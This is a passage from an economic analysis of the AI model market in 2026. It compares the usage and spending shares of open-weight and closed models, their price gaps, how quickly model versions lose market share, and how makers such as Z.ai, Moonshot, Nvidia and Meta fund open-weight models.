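| Source of the data | Date | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures: US companies | September 2025 | 11% | 6% |
| Menlo Ventures: US companies | September 2026 | 19% | 4% |
| Databricks: models it hosts | July 2026 | 7.3% | – |
| Databricks: models it hosts | November 2026 | 30.9% | – |
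| Vercel: gateway | June 2026 | 29% | just under 4% |
| Vercel: gateway | July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| Vercel: gateway | August 2026 | 56% | 14% |
| Vercel: gateway | October 2026 | over 70% | – |
| OpenRouter: marketplace | Late 2025 | about 33% | – |
| OpenRouter: marketplace | 2026 | 69% | – |

### Why the figures disagree

Vercel's 56% and Menlo's 19% are only a month apart, so timing explains little of the difference. Differences between their customers explain more. Developers often choose a gateway because they want to use several models or switch between them easily. A company that wants only Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic, and then none of its tokens pass through Vercel or OpenRouter.

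Suppose that for every 100 tokens companies send through a gateway, they send another 200 directly to the makers of closed models. If 56 of the gateway tokens go to open-weight models, the open-weight share of all 300 tokens is 19%. Nobody has measured the real ratio of direct to gateway use, but this example shows that both estimates could be right. Direct purchases are large. Menlo Ventures estimates that companies spend $24 billion a year on the closed labs' own coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

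The open-weight share also depends on the kind of work. In July, it was 7.3% at Databricks and 36% at Vercel. Many of Vercel's customers build products for the public, which can involve huge numbers of simple requests. In *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (Vercel, 2026), consumer products accounted for 43% of June's tokens but 26% of spending, while business products accounted for 46% of tokens and 60% of spending.

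Agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, let a few heavy users strongly affect any count of tokens. A person who asks a chatbot 20 questions a day, at 1,000 tokens each, uses 20,000 tokens. An agent working on a large program might make 200 requests in a day and send 50,000 tokens of code and notes with each one, using 10 million tokens, as many as 500 such people. If its owner moved it to a different model, the token shares would shift as if all 500 people had switched. On OpenRouter, agents now generate 80% of tokens, according to Menlo Ventures, and their traffic has grown 37-fold since February 2026, compared with fivefold for people.

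Counting companies instead of tokens gives a much lower figure for open-weight use. Ramp, which provides payment cards and expense software to US businesses, tracks how many of its customers pay inference hosts and similar services, its best proxy for the use of open-weight and Chinese models. The share of AI-buying businesses paying for these services rose from 4.5% in January 2026 to 6.1% in July, as Fortune (2026) reports. In June, these businesses spent a median of $248 per employee on AI, about 23 times as much as the median AI-buying business, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. Ramp also found that open-weight and Chinese models did not appear to be replacing OpenAI or Anthropic at these companies. Its proxy probably misses businesses that get open-weight models through a large cloud provider, since the bill would show only the provider's name.

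Vercel's shares of tokens and spending understate the open-weight share because they include only four open-weight developers (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai) and leave out models such as Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Vercel also values every request at the developer's published price. If large customers get bigger discounts on closed models than on open-weight ones, the true open-weight share of spending is higher still.

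The price gap between closed and open-weight models varies less across sources than usage does. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) calculates from Vercel's August data that a closed token cost about 7.8 times as much as an open-weight one. Menlo's prices give a ratio of 5.4. If Menlo's companies had faced Vercel's price ratio, about 3% of their spending would have gone to open-weight models instead of 4%. The higher open-weight share of spending at Vercel therefore comes entirely from its customers' heavier use of those models.

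All of these figures leave out a great deal of use. Lambert reports that Fireworks, an inference host, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day just for models that customers have adapted for themselves. That is about 280 trillion a week, well above the roughly 160 trillion a week that Menlo's figures imply for all of OpenRouter. Amazon and Microsoft also host open-weight models, but Lambert has not seen them separate this business from the rest. Gateways also don't count what companies run on their own servers.

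Consumer chatbots are probably the largest omission on the closed side. Gateway data and company surveys both miss people who use closed models through apps such as ChatGPT or Gemini. Including these conversations would raise the closed share, at least outside China. Menlo's 19% is the better guide to overall usage among US businesses. Gateway data is more useful for tracking how quickly developers who can easily switch are changing models.

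### Which closed models lost ground

On Vercel's gateway, open-weight models took most of their early gains from Google's cheap closed models. Google's share of tokens fell from nearly 40% in April to 11% in July, while DeepSeek's rose from under 1% to a quarter, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Google's models had handled much of the inexpensive bulk work, especially for personal assistants, and most of the share Google lost went to DeepSeek. In July, DeepSeek's cheapest model, V4 Flash, processed more tokens than all of Google's models combined.

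Anthropic, which sells nothing at the bottom of the market, was much less affected. Its share of Vercel's tokens fell from 32% in June to 30% in July, while its share of spending rose from 61% to 65%, then slipped to 64% in August. Up to that point, open-weight models were mainly competing with other cheap models.

The first sign of a change came with two more expensive open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM 5.2 in June and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. Both are for long agent tasks, for which companies had mostly bought closed models. Vercel found that they cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models and accounted for the whole increase in open-weight spending in July.

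Spending on closed models through the gateway still grew by about 30% in July, even though their share of spending fell from 96% to 91%, because total spending rose 37%. Spending on open-weight models roughly tripled, from a much smaller base. These figures cover one month on one gateway and use list prices, but they fit Menlo's finding that sales of both kinds of model grew strongly over the year.

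Volume and value diverge in the same way in the phone market, where Apple collects about half of manufacturers' revenue from about a fifth of units. But Apple's share of units took twelve years to rise from 16% to 20%, while open-weight models' share of Vercel's tokens rose from 7% to 56% in eight months, according to *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026).

The customers who moved quickly from Google to DeepSeek could leave DeepSeek just as easily. Vercel says that changing models takes one line of code. Among teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in five changed at least a quarter of their mix of models.

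### Who makes the open-weight models

Chinese companies received 89% of the money that US businesses spent on open-weight models in September 2026, according to a Menlo estimate that 岳 reports. Open-weight models received only 4% of all spending on models, so each developer's share of the whole market was small, as the third column shows.

| Developer and model | Share of US companies' open-weight spending | Approximate share of all their model spending |
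|---|---|---|
| Moonshot (Kimi) | 61% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek | 15% | 0.6% |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 11% | 0.4% |
| Meta (Llama) | 7% | 0.3% |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 3% | 0.1% |

This ranking of developers is new. Aubakirova and colleagues counted the tokens that each open-weight developer's models processed on OpenRouter from November 2024 to November 2025. DeepSeek led with 14.4 trillion, followed by Qwen with 5.6 trillion, Llama with 4.0 trillion and the French company Mistral with 2.9 trillion. Moonshot was ninth with 0.9 trillion, less than 3% of the total for the ten largest. Chinese open-weight models had only 1% of usage among US companies in Menlo's 2025 report, according to stateofai.pages.dev.

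Part of the difference is again between measuring tokens and measuring spending. Kimi K3 is expensive for an open-weight model, so it can lead in spending with a modest share of use. If companies paid an average of $1 per million tokens for Kimi, its 61% of open-weight spending would correspond to about 8% of open-weight tokens, because the average price across all open-weight models was $0.13 per million. DeepSeek could then have several times as many tokens as Kimi and a quarter of the revenue. On Vercel's gateway, DeepSeek had a quarter of all tokens in July, while the other three open-weight developers together had about 11%.

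The leading open-weight models also keep changing. In late 2024, two DeepSeek models regularly accounted for over half of open-weight tokens on OpenRouter. A year later, Aubakirova and colleagues found that no single model had more than a quarter. *The AI 'death zone' is here* (Minevich, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the five most-used models on the site, open or closed, were from Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Alibaba and Moonshot. The open tier has kept growing while individual suppliers have gained and lost share, so a forecast for the tier is safer than one for Moonshot or DeepSeek.

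Spending figures for open-weight models also omit products that companies build from them and sell under their own names. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a popular AI code editor, released a coding model called Composer 2. Its announcement did not mention that Composer 2 was based on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Cursor confirmed this after a user noticed a reference to Kimi in the model's internal name. Lee Robinson of Cursor said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing used for Composer 2, and Cursor's own further training for the rest. Moonshot said Cursor was using Kimi legitimately, through a commercial arrangement with Fireworks.

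Cursor did not publish Composer 2's weights, so Composer 2 is a closed model built on an open-weight one, Kimi. Many Cursor subscribers have probably never heard of Kimi, and a manager answering a survey would have no reason to count a Cursor subscription as spending on open-weight models.

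## Why do buyers still pay more for closed models?

In mid-2025, a company that used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 could have switched to Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 235B, which scored higher on tests of science and coding and cost $0.18 per million input tokens instead of $2.00. GPT-4.1 still got far more use. Nagle and Yue (2025) found many such pairs in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*. Either buyers were wasting money, or they were paying for something the tests did not measure. If the premium rests on habit, it should shrink as buyers learn about the alternatives, but if closed models do better work, it can last as long as they stay ahead.

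### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months on average, according to the research group Epoch AI. But the meaning of that figure depends on how researchers calculate the lag.

For each week, Nagle and Yue take the best closed model and count the weeks until an open-weight model matches its score. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the average lag fell from 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 to 13 weeks in the first half of 2025.

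This average can be much shorter than the wait after a new release. Suppose a closed model is released in January and remains the best closed model until an open-weight model matches it 26 weeks later. The remaining wait is 26 weeks in the first week, 25 in the next, and close to zero by the end, so it averages about 13 weeks. But a buyer who wanted that capability in January would have to wait the full 26 weeks or pay for the closed model.

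Another way to estimate how far open-weight models lag behind the best models is to divide the capability gap by the speed at which the best models improve. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu combine dozens of benchmarks into one scale. Its unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely models' capabilities vary. The gap between the best model and the best open-weight one fell from 0.76 units in early 2024 to 0.39 in spring 2026. The best models improved by 1.03 units a year, so the lag shrank from about nine months to four and a half.

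The quality gap between closed and open-weight models depends on how fast the best models improve, as well as how many months open-weight models lag behind. If the best models started improving twice as fast and open-weight models stayed four and a half months behind, the gap would double. In the earlier worked example, the closed firm's profit depends on this gap, so faster progress could help closed makers even if open-weight makers copied them as quickly as they do now.

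### The price gap at equal measured quality

Closed models cost more than open-weight models even when their measured capabilities are similar. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compared the prices of 152 models in December 2025, adjusting for their benchmark scores, the length of text they could handle and whether they reasoned step by step. Open-weight models were 85–91% cheaper, depending on what else the comparison adjusted for.

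The price gap is almost as large between open-weight and closed models from the same developer, so a famous name cannot be the main reason for it. Competition among the companies that host the models explains more. Nagle and Yue counted 16 companies selling access to the open-weight DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and Microsoft sold GPT-5. Five services sold Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but all at the same price. The developer of a closed model can therefore keep a profit margin that hosts of an open-weight model lose by undercutting each other.

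Buyers do not all want the most capable model. On OpenRouter in late 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that the models people used for programming averaged 0.51 on a combined benchmark index, compared with 0.32 for translation. The best available model scored over 0.7, but buyers had decided it was not worth its price for most work, and about 90% of all tokens went through models that scored no more than 0.6.

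### The $24.8 billion estimate

Nagle and Yue used 14 weeks of OpenRouter data from the summer of 2025 to find closed models that had an open-weight alternative with both a higher benchmark score and a lower price. To estimate the apparent waste, they calculated how much buyers would have saved by moving all of each closed model's work to its alternative.

They repeated this with four benchmarks and three rules for choosing among several alternatives. The savings ranged from 57% to 80% of all spending on the platform, with a median of 70.6%, and average benchmark scores would have risen by about 14%. Nagle and Yue then estimated the whole market for model access at $35.1 billion for 2025, by projecting forward a Menlo Ventures estimate, and applied the median to get savings of $24.8 billion. With other estimates of the market's size and the full range of savings rates, the savings range from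 $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

The final step is the weakest because OpenRouter handled about 1% of the market or less. Nagle and Yue argue that its users are unusually willing to try open-weight models, so buyers elsewhere may forgo even more savings. But large companies often negotiate discounts on closed models, so they would save less by switching.

The estimate also assumes that every model needs the same number of tokens for a job. If Qwen used five times as many as GPT-4.1, work that costs $2.00 on GPT-4.1 would cost $0.90 on Qwen rather than $0.18, and the saving would fall from 91% to 55%. If buyers had begun to leave closed models in such numbers, the makers would probably have cut their prices.

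### Were buyers wasting the money?

Nagle and Yue treat the $24.8 billion as a measure of everything that influences buyers besides price and benchmark scores, and do not claim that all of it was waste. The reasons they suggest for buyers paying more include switching costs, trusted brands, poor information and real quality that benchmarks miss. Later data help to distinguish between them.

Poor information is unlikely to explain why the heaviest users pay more for closed models. Zhang, Zhang and Xu followed 277 applications on OpenRouter and found that a new frontier version typically entered an application's ten most-used models within a week of reaching the platform, so these developers keep up with releases. Other companies may not follow new releases closely. On Microsoft's Azure cloud in mid-2025, Demirer and colleagues found that about half of the companies used only one model in a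 given month, and most of the rest did nearly all their work with one. Nagle and Yue also met organizations that wrongly believed using an open-weight model would expose their data to competitors.

Switching costs are low on OpenRouter, but developers still have to check that a new model works in their product. Zhang, Zhang and Xu estimate that half of the eventual shift to a better model happens within five and a half weeks. That delay can explain why an outdated model keeps some of its users for a few months, but not why buyers would pay ten times as much for years.

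Some users stay much longer. Aubakirova and colleagues found that about 40% of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still active on that model five months later. The researchers think these models were the first to solve certain problems, so developers built their systems around them. However, this measure counts anyone who comes back at all, including a developer who has moved nearly all their work elsewhere.

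The evidence on brands is mixed. Nagle and Yue found that open-weight models were used 63–88% less than closed models with similar prices and scores. Zhang, Zhang and Xu compared open and closed models from the same developer and found no clear penalty for open weights. Buyers may therefore prefer certain developers without objecting to open weights themselves. But this comparison is not a strong test, because it relies only on developers that sell both kinds of model.

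The benchmarks probably missed something important. About half of OpenRouter's tokens are used for programming, and developers increasingly use agents that have to navigate a large program, change several files and recover from mistakes. Of the four benchmarks that Nagle and Yue used, only LiveCodeBench tests coding, and its problems come from programming competitions. A model can be very good at these problems and still be unreliable in a long job.

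Reliability matters more in long jobs because errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 50-step job without an error about 61% of the time, while one at 97% does so only about 22% of the time. It could therefore be worth paying much more for a model that scores two points higher on a test, especially if an engineer has to repair the failures.

Buyers' reactions to new models also suggest differences that the scores did not capture. Demirer and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, drew users almost entirely from Claude 3.5 Sonnet rather than from other makers' models. Many developers kept using Claude 3.7 after Claude 4 came out with better scores.

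Open-weight models have since roughly doubled their share of OpenRouter's tokens, after their makers released stronger models for agents and very cheap ones for simple work. Many buyers were evidently ready to leave closed models once they had a good enough alternative, which is further evidence against attributing the $24.8 billion mainly to waste or loyalty. Some of it was probably the cost of slow adjustment, but much of it looks like payment for real quality.

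### Does price matter to buyers?

Aubakirova and colleagues found almost no relationship between price and use across models on OpenRouter. A 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more tokens. Demirer and colleagues, using data from the same marketplace, found a response about twenty times as large. The estimates differ because the two teams studied different questions.

Aubakirova and colleagues compared price and usage across models without adjusting for quality. Suppose a very good model costs $10 and a mediocre one costs $1, and each processes a trillion tokens. A line through these two points is flat, so price appears not to matter. But if the mediocre model also cost $10, almost nobody would use it.

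Demirer and colleagues estimated how much more use went with a 1% lower price, a measure economists call the price elasticity of demand. When they ignored which model each host sold, the figure was 0.55%. When they compared only hosts of the same open-weight model, which removes most differences in quality, it was 1.08%. It was 1.11% after they also allowed for lasting differences between hosts.

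The table puts these results beside two estimates from Zhang, Zhang and Xu.

| What the researchers compared | Extra use with a 10% lower price |
|---|---|
| Different models, ignoring quality (Aubakirova and colleagues) | 0.5–0.7% |
| Different models, allowing for capability (Zhang, Zhang and Xu) | about 8% |
| The same closed model after a price change, once buyers have adjusted (Zhang, Zhang and Xu) | about 10% |
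| Different hosts of the same open-weight model (Demirer and colleagues) | about 12% |

Buyers respond more to price when products are more alike, but 12% is still a weak response between sellers of an identical model. Hosts differ in reliability and speed, and some run the same model more than five times as fast as others. OpenRouter's software also favours cheaper hosts unless the user chooses a host, so part of the response comes from the software rather than from buyers.

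The estimated effect of changing a closed model's own price is uncertain, with a plausible range of 4–17%, because such changes are rare. Zhang, Zhang and Xu's estimate of how fast developers move implies that only 12% of the full effect arrives in the week of the change and 89% within about four months. A company that raised the price of its closed model and saw no immediate loss of customers could therefore badly overestimate how secure its position is.

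The value of the closed models' lead depends heavily on which elasticity estimate is right. Zhang, Zhang and Xu estimate that a lead of 0.39 units, the gap in spring 2026, multiplies a model's use by about 2.9 at equal prices. The table shows what happens if the leading model costs ten times as much as the open-weight one.

| Price elasticity | Leading model's tokens, relative to the open-weight model's | Leading model's revenue, relative to the open-weight model's |
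|---|---|---|
| 0.69, from comparing models | 59% | 5.9 times |
| 1.87, from assuming that makers set the most profitable prices | 4% | 0.4 times |

The lower elasticity fits the usage data, where closed models receive most of the money but have a smaller lead, or none, in tokens. But Zhang, Zhang and Xu think it is probably too low, because expensive models may have strengths that the benchmarks miss. An elasticity that low also implies that makers could earn more by raising their prices, which they would presumably have done. If the true figure is closer to 1.87, a tenfold price premium requires a larger quality lead than the benchmarks show.

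### How long does a premium last?

A better model earns a premium only until its rivals catch up. Zhang, Zhang and Xu measured how quickly this happens using weekly OpenRouter data from February 2024 to October 2026. They tracked 62 frontier versions, each among the most capable 10% of available models when it was released. They began measuring four weeks after release to give developers time to adopt each version.

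The typical model version lost half of its share of revenue within twelve weeks and three-quarters within twenty. After a year it kept about 4% of its earlier share. Its price hardly changed, so the loss came from customers moving to other models. Newer versions from rival makers took about four-fifths of the lost share, and the maker's own newer versions took most of the rest.

OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold over a typical version's first year, so a version could lose share without losing sales. Versions still on sale after a year earned only 8% less than they had near launch. Closed makers' total revenue grew more slowly than OpenRouter's, and at that slower rate a version's sales would have fallen by 67–78%.

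Zhang, Zhang and Xu explain the decline with a short formula:

rate of decline = θ × (1 − *s*) × *g*

Here θ (theta) measures how strongly buyers respond to capability, *s* is the version's market share, and *g* is how fast rival models improve. A version cannot improve after release, so it falls further behind each week. It loses customers faster when buyers care more about capability or rivals improve faster.

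In programming, θ is 3.03 and rivals improve by 1.04 units a year. For a model with a small market share, the formula gives a rate of decline of about 3.1 a year, or 5.9% a week. At that rate, the share would halve in about 12 weeks. It actually halved in 9 weeks.

| Use | Share of classified tokens | Effect of a 0.39-unit lead on use, at equal prices | Weeks for a frontier version's share to halve: formula | Weeks to halve: actual |
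|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | 3.3 times | 12 | 9 |
| Technology | 22% | 2.2 times | 17 | 14 |
| Science | 10% | 2.0 times | 18 | 15 |
| Role-play | 10% | 2.4 times | 18 | 29 |
| Finance | 2.5% | 2.4 times | 15 | 19 |
| Legal | 0.9% | 1.8 times | 26 | 22 |
| Translation | 0.9% | 2.0 times | 22 | no decline |
| Health | 0.8% | 1.9 times | 22 | 38 |
| Trivia | 0.1% | 1.2 times | 63 | 37 |

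The formula works well on average across twelve uses, including for versions released after the period Zhang, Zhang and Xu used to estimate θ. It fails for translation, where new versions keep gaining users for most of their first year. In 2026, models more than a year old processed 12% of translation tokens, compared with 0.2% of programming tokens. Companies whose translation service already works well have little reason to test every new release.

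The estimated effects of a 0.39-unit lead use data up to May 2025 and may overstate its effects today. After that date, buyers across the whole platform responded about a fifth less strongly to capability. Zhang, Zhang and Xu suggest this is because most traffic now goes to a few leading models that differ little from one another.

These half-lives combine open-weight and closed versions, so they cannot show which kind lasts longer. The limited evidence on individual models suggests no large difference. In the four weeks after a comparable rival appeared, the open-weight DeepSeek V3 lost about 15% of its revenue share on average. Among closed models, GPT-4o lost 16%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each lost about 25%.

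Zhang, Zhang and Xu estimate how better open-weight models would affect closed makers, but they calculated this effect rather than observing it. They predict that the narrower gap alone would raise demand for the alternative to proprietary models from 19% to 39%. The 19% is an imperfect measure of open-weight use because it includes free services and small or unidentified models but excludes paid open-weight models whose capability the researchers could measure.

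A maker can hold its position much longer than any of its models can. Anthropic had the highest revenue on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks. Its individual models rose and fell as other makers' models did, but it kept replacing them, typically within a week or so of a rival's release. By the formula, a leading maker that stopped releasing models would lose about 87% of its share in a year.

This makes the premium expensive to maintain. Zhang, Zhang and Xu calculate that if 60% of revenue is left after running costs, a version must reach annualized sales of about three times its development cost within a month of launch to pay for itself. A model that cost $1 billion to develop would need to be selling at a rate of about $3 billion a year by then. The required sales are lower when several versions share the same basic training and makers learn something from each version that helps them build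 the next.

### Cheap models from the closed makers

Makers of closed models also sell cheap ones, which compete with open-weight models for simple work. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, matched the overall benchmark score of the earlier flagship GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Buyers willing to wait for an earlier flagship's quality at a low price no longer need an open-weight model to get it.

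Cheap closed models have already taken business from open-weight ones. Demirer and colleagues found that the open-weight share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. They attribute the fall to cheap closed models from Elon Musk's xAI, especially Grok Code Fast 1. Aubakirova and colleagues, using OpenRouter's records, put the share closer to a third in late 2025. They also note that some applications offered an xAI model for free, so part of its success may have come from a promotion.

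For people who used open-weight models in 2025, closed models were often a close substitute. Nagle and Yue calculated what these users would have paid if open-weight models had disappeared and they had moved to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. Total spending would have risen by only 1.0–3.5%, because many open-weight models had inexpensive closed alternatives such as Google's Flash-Lite. The calculation doesn't account for the possibility that makers of closed models might have charged more without open-weight competition.

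Low prices may not last, whoever makes the model. Google more than tripled the price of Gemini 2.5 Flash in July 2025, after developers had adopted it, and DeepSeek nearly quadrupled the price of V4 Flash in August 2026. Buyers of an open-weight model can at least look for a cheaper host.

Closed makers that sell a cheap model also risk losing some customers for their own premium model. Refusing to sell one would not keep those customers for long if a rival offered something similar. Cheap closed models help their makers compete with open-weight ones, but they also limit what those makers can charge for their previous flagship.

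### Which uses can support a premium?

Programming offers the largest premium, but also the one that is hardest to keep. Buyers respond more strongly to capability there than in any other use in the table, failures are expensive, and programming accounts for half of OpenRouter's tokens. But programmers are also the quickest to leave a model once a better one appears. The premium therefore goes to whichever makers are ahead at the time, and it would shrink quickly if open-weight models caught up on long agent tasks. Technology and science questions follow a similar pattern, though users switch models more slowly.

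In translation and trivia, by contrast, a model can keep its users for a long time, but they pay very little. Demirer and colleagues found an average price of $0.17 per million input tokens for translation, compared with $1.40 for search engine optimization (making websites rank higher in search results). Cheap models, open-weight or closed, already do most translation well enough. Premium makers also have little to gain from role-play. Aubakirova and colleagues found that people used models for role-play nearly as much as for programming in 2025, at a low cost per token, and that role-play and casual chat often made up more than two-thirds of DeepSeek's traffic.

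A single model version comes closest to keeping a premium in finance and health. Buyers in these fields paid more than the median price per token in 2025, and versions lose share slowly. But these uses make up only about 3% of OpenRouter's classified tokens. High stakes do not guarantee a high price, since legal work cost just $0.16 per million input tokens.

OpenRouter's customers can switch models more easily than most buyers. Zhang, Zhang and Xu expect large companies with long contracts and carefully tested systems to switch more slowly, so makers of closed models can probably charge them a premium for longer. As with Oracle's database, slow switching would protect existing sales more than it would win new projects.

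## Who will keep paying to train open-weight models?

Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model and a suitable licence can sell access to it without having paid to train it. Suppose a model cost $300 million to train and costs $1 per million tokens to run. If its maker is the only seller and charges $2 per million, it recovers the training cost after 300 trillion tokens, about two weeks of all the traffic on OpenRouter. If competing hosts push the price down to $1.05, the maker has to sell 6,000 trillion tokens itself, or about 37 weeks of that traffic. By then most customers will probably have moved to a newer model.

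Prices do not always fall that far. Most hosts of Kimi K3 charged the same as Moonshot in July 2026, perhaps because chips were scarce and hosts could fill their machines without a discount. But the scarcity also hurt Moonshot. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reports that the company stopped taking new subscriptions that month because it lacked computing power. Customers it turned away could soon go to an outside host.

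A developer can try to collect a share of what companies earn from hosting its model, as Moonshot has with its licence. Goldman Sachs thinks other Chinese developers could also start charging cloud platforms (Dina, 2026, *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*).

A maker can also sell a model for a while before publishing its weights. Moonshot was selling K3 subscriptions by 20 July and released the weights on 27 July. If a model's revenue halves every 12 weeks, it earns about a fifth of its lifetime revenue in the first four weeks, so even a short delay is valuable. A maker that needs money could lengthen the delay without formally giving up on open weights.

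### Can sales pay for the next model?

Z.ai has published accounts since it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. The table uses figures from 李's *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%* and 虎嗅网's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026). A dollar was worth about 6.8 yuan.

| Z.ai, in yuan | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 191 million | 954 million |
| Revenue from selling access to models | 29 million | 825 million |
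| Gross margin on that access | –0.4% | 24.6% |
| Gross profit, whole company | 95 million | 252 million |
| Research and development | 1.6 billion | 2.1 billion |
| Adjusted net loss | 1.75 billion | 1.96 billion |

Z.ai now makes money on each sale of model access. It roughly doubled its average price in 2026 while its cost per token fell by about 80%. But its gross profit covered only 12% of its research and development spending, which grew by more than three times as much as gross profit did.

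Sales have since risen quickly. Z.ai told investors that its model platform's annualized revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) reached $1.6 billion in August. That implies revenue of about 900 million yuan for the month, almost as much as in the whole first half. Six months at that rate, with a 24.6% gross margin, would produce 1.3 billion yuan of gross profit, or 62% of what Z.ai spent on research in the first half. To cover all of that spending at the same margin, Z.ai would need monthly revenue of about 1.4 billion yuan.

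It is therefore too early to rule out selling access as a way to pay for open-weight models. But August was only one month, and Z.ai's research costs are likely to rise because its next flagship model has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as its current one.

For now, investors make up the difference. In July, Z.ai sold new shares for about HK$31.4 billion ($4 billion), enough to fund more than six years of research at the rate it spent in the first half of the year. The buyers paid HK$1,588 a share, but by the end of August the price had fallen about a quarter, to HK$1,195, which could make the next share sale harder.

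Moonshot depends even more on investors' expectations. Its annualized revenue passed $300 million in mid-June, with over 70% from selling model access to developers and businesses (李, 2026, *Kimi估值升至315亿美元 ARR突破3亿美元 API收入增长400%*). In July it raised $3.5 billion at a $35 billion valuation (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation*, whose headline uses Singapore dollars). That equalled almost twelve years of sales at the June rate, although K3 will have raised sales since then. By August Moonshot had reportedly opened another round at a $50 billion valuation, the last before a planned stock market listing (TechNode, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly opens pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation*).

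DeepSeek publishes no accounts. High-Flyer, a hedge fund that DeepSeek's founder also started, paid for the company's early models. *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months* (Dina, 2026) reports that in June 2026 DeepSeek was also looking for outside money, at a valuation of $59 billion. A hedge fund owner can give models away for as long as he likes, but outside investors will eventually want a return and may press DeepSeek to raise prices or keep its best models closed.

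### Sponsors that earn their money elsewhere

Nvidia has the clearest reason to pay for models it gives away, because almost everyone who runs a large model needs chips. *Wired* reported in March 2026 that Nvidia would spend $26 billion over five years, or $5.2 billion a year, on open-weight models, including its Nemotron series. Nvidia keeps roughly 70 cents of each dollar of sales after the cost of making its products, so the models would cover their cost if they brought in another $7.4 billion of sales a year. That is about 3.4% of its revenue in the year to January 2026, which was $216 billion.

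Nvidia can sell chips to run other companies' free models without training any itself. It has more reason to pay for training its own Nemotron models if those companies stop releasing theirs, or if their models start to run better on other chips. But the closed AI companies are among the biggest users of Nvidia's chips, so it may not want Nemotron to take too much of their business.

Alibaba hopes its open-weight Qwen models will help it sell cloud computing. Its cloud division had revenue of 118 billion yuan, about $16 billion, in the year to March 2025. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* notes that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, counted more than 150,000 models derived from Qwen by August 2026. Alibaba charges customers who run Qwen on its cloud but earns little from those who run it elsewhere. This may explain why it has not always published its best work. It kept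 its September 2025 flagship, Qwen3-Max, closed, and its licence for the later Qwen3.8-Max restricts larger commercial users.

Meta, which earns nearly all its money from advertising, has changed its policy on releasing model weights twice in a year. It published the weights of its Llama models until 2025. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark without releasing the weights, though it planned an open version, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026). With version 1.1 it charged developers for access for the first time (*Meta Sparks A Price War*). In August it promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that America needed an answer to Chinese open-weight models (Fortune, *Meta brandishes open source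 AI models again*, 2026).

Meta kept that promise on 15 October by releasing Muse Spark Open. The model has 816 billion parameters, and seven outside services offered it on the first day, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Many developers can use it for free, but the licence has what Meta calls "limited commercial terms". By then Meta had already launched a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it wants to keep proprietary (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

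Releasing the weights of its second-best model can make sense for a company like Meta. It limits what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge for models of similar quality, and Meta can still sell Muse Wonder. But the profit from a closed model depends on its lead over the free one, so the company has a reason to keep that lead wide. If users of open-weight models relied on such companies, they could keep getting new models, but those models would remain worse than the companies' closed ones.

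Public money is much scarcer. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million over five years, about half of it from Nvidia, to open models at the Allen Institute for AI, the maker of OLMo. The combined commitment is about $30 million a year, a twentieth of what Z.ai spends on research. OpenEuroLLM, a European project, has a total budget of €37.4 million. Grants of this size can pay for research and smaller models released with their data and code, but not for a series of frontier models.

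Governments can also invest in model developers. State-backed funds in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu bought stakes in Z.ai in March 2025. A city that wants a local AI industry may accept a lower return than a private investor would, so some of the outside funding for Chinese models could continue even if profits are slow to come.

### What a maker might gain from openness

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, by Xu, Wang, Chen and Xie, considers why a company might share its technology even though a rival could benefit. In their theoretical model, an AI developer sells to one business customer over two periods. In the first, the developer sets a fee and decides how much material, such as weights, documentation and tools, to publish. The customer then pays to adapt the AI model to its own product, and learns how to do so more cheaply next time. In the second period, a rival offers its own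 AI model, and the customer chooses between the two.

Openness makes the first model cheaper to adapt, so the customer uses it more and gains experience that gives them a reason to stay. But the customer can also reuse some of the published material with the rival's model, which makes switching cheaper. The maker's best choice depends on how much the customer's experience is worth.

| Value of the customer's experience | Name of the strategy | Fee | Openness | What the customer does next |
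|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Harvest | High | Full | Moves to the rival |
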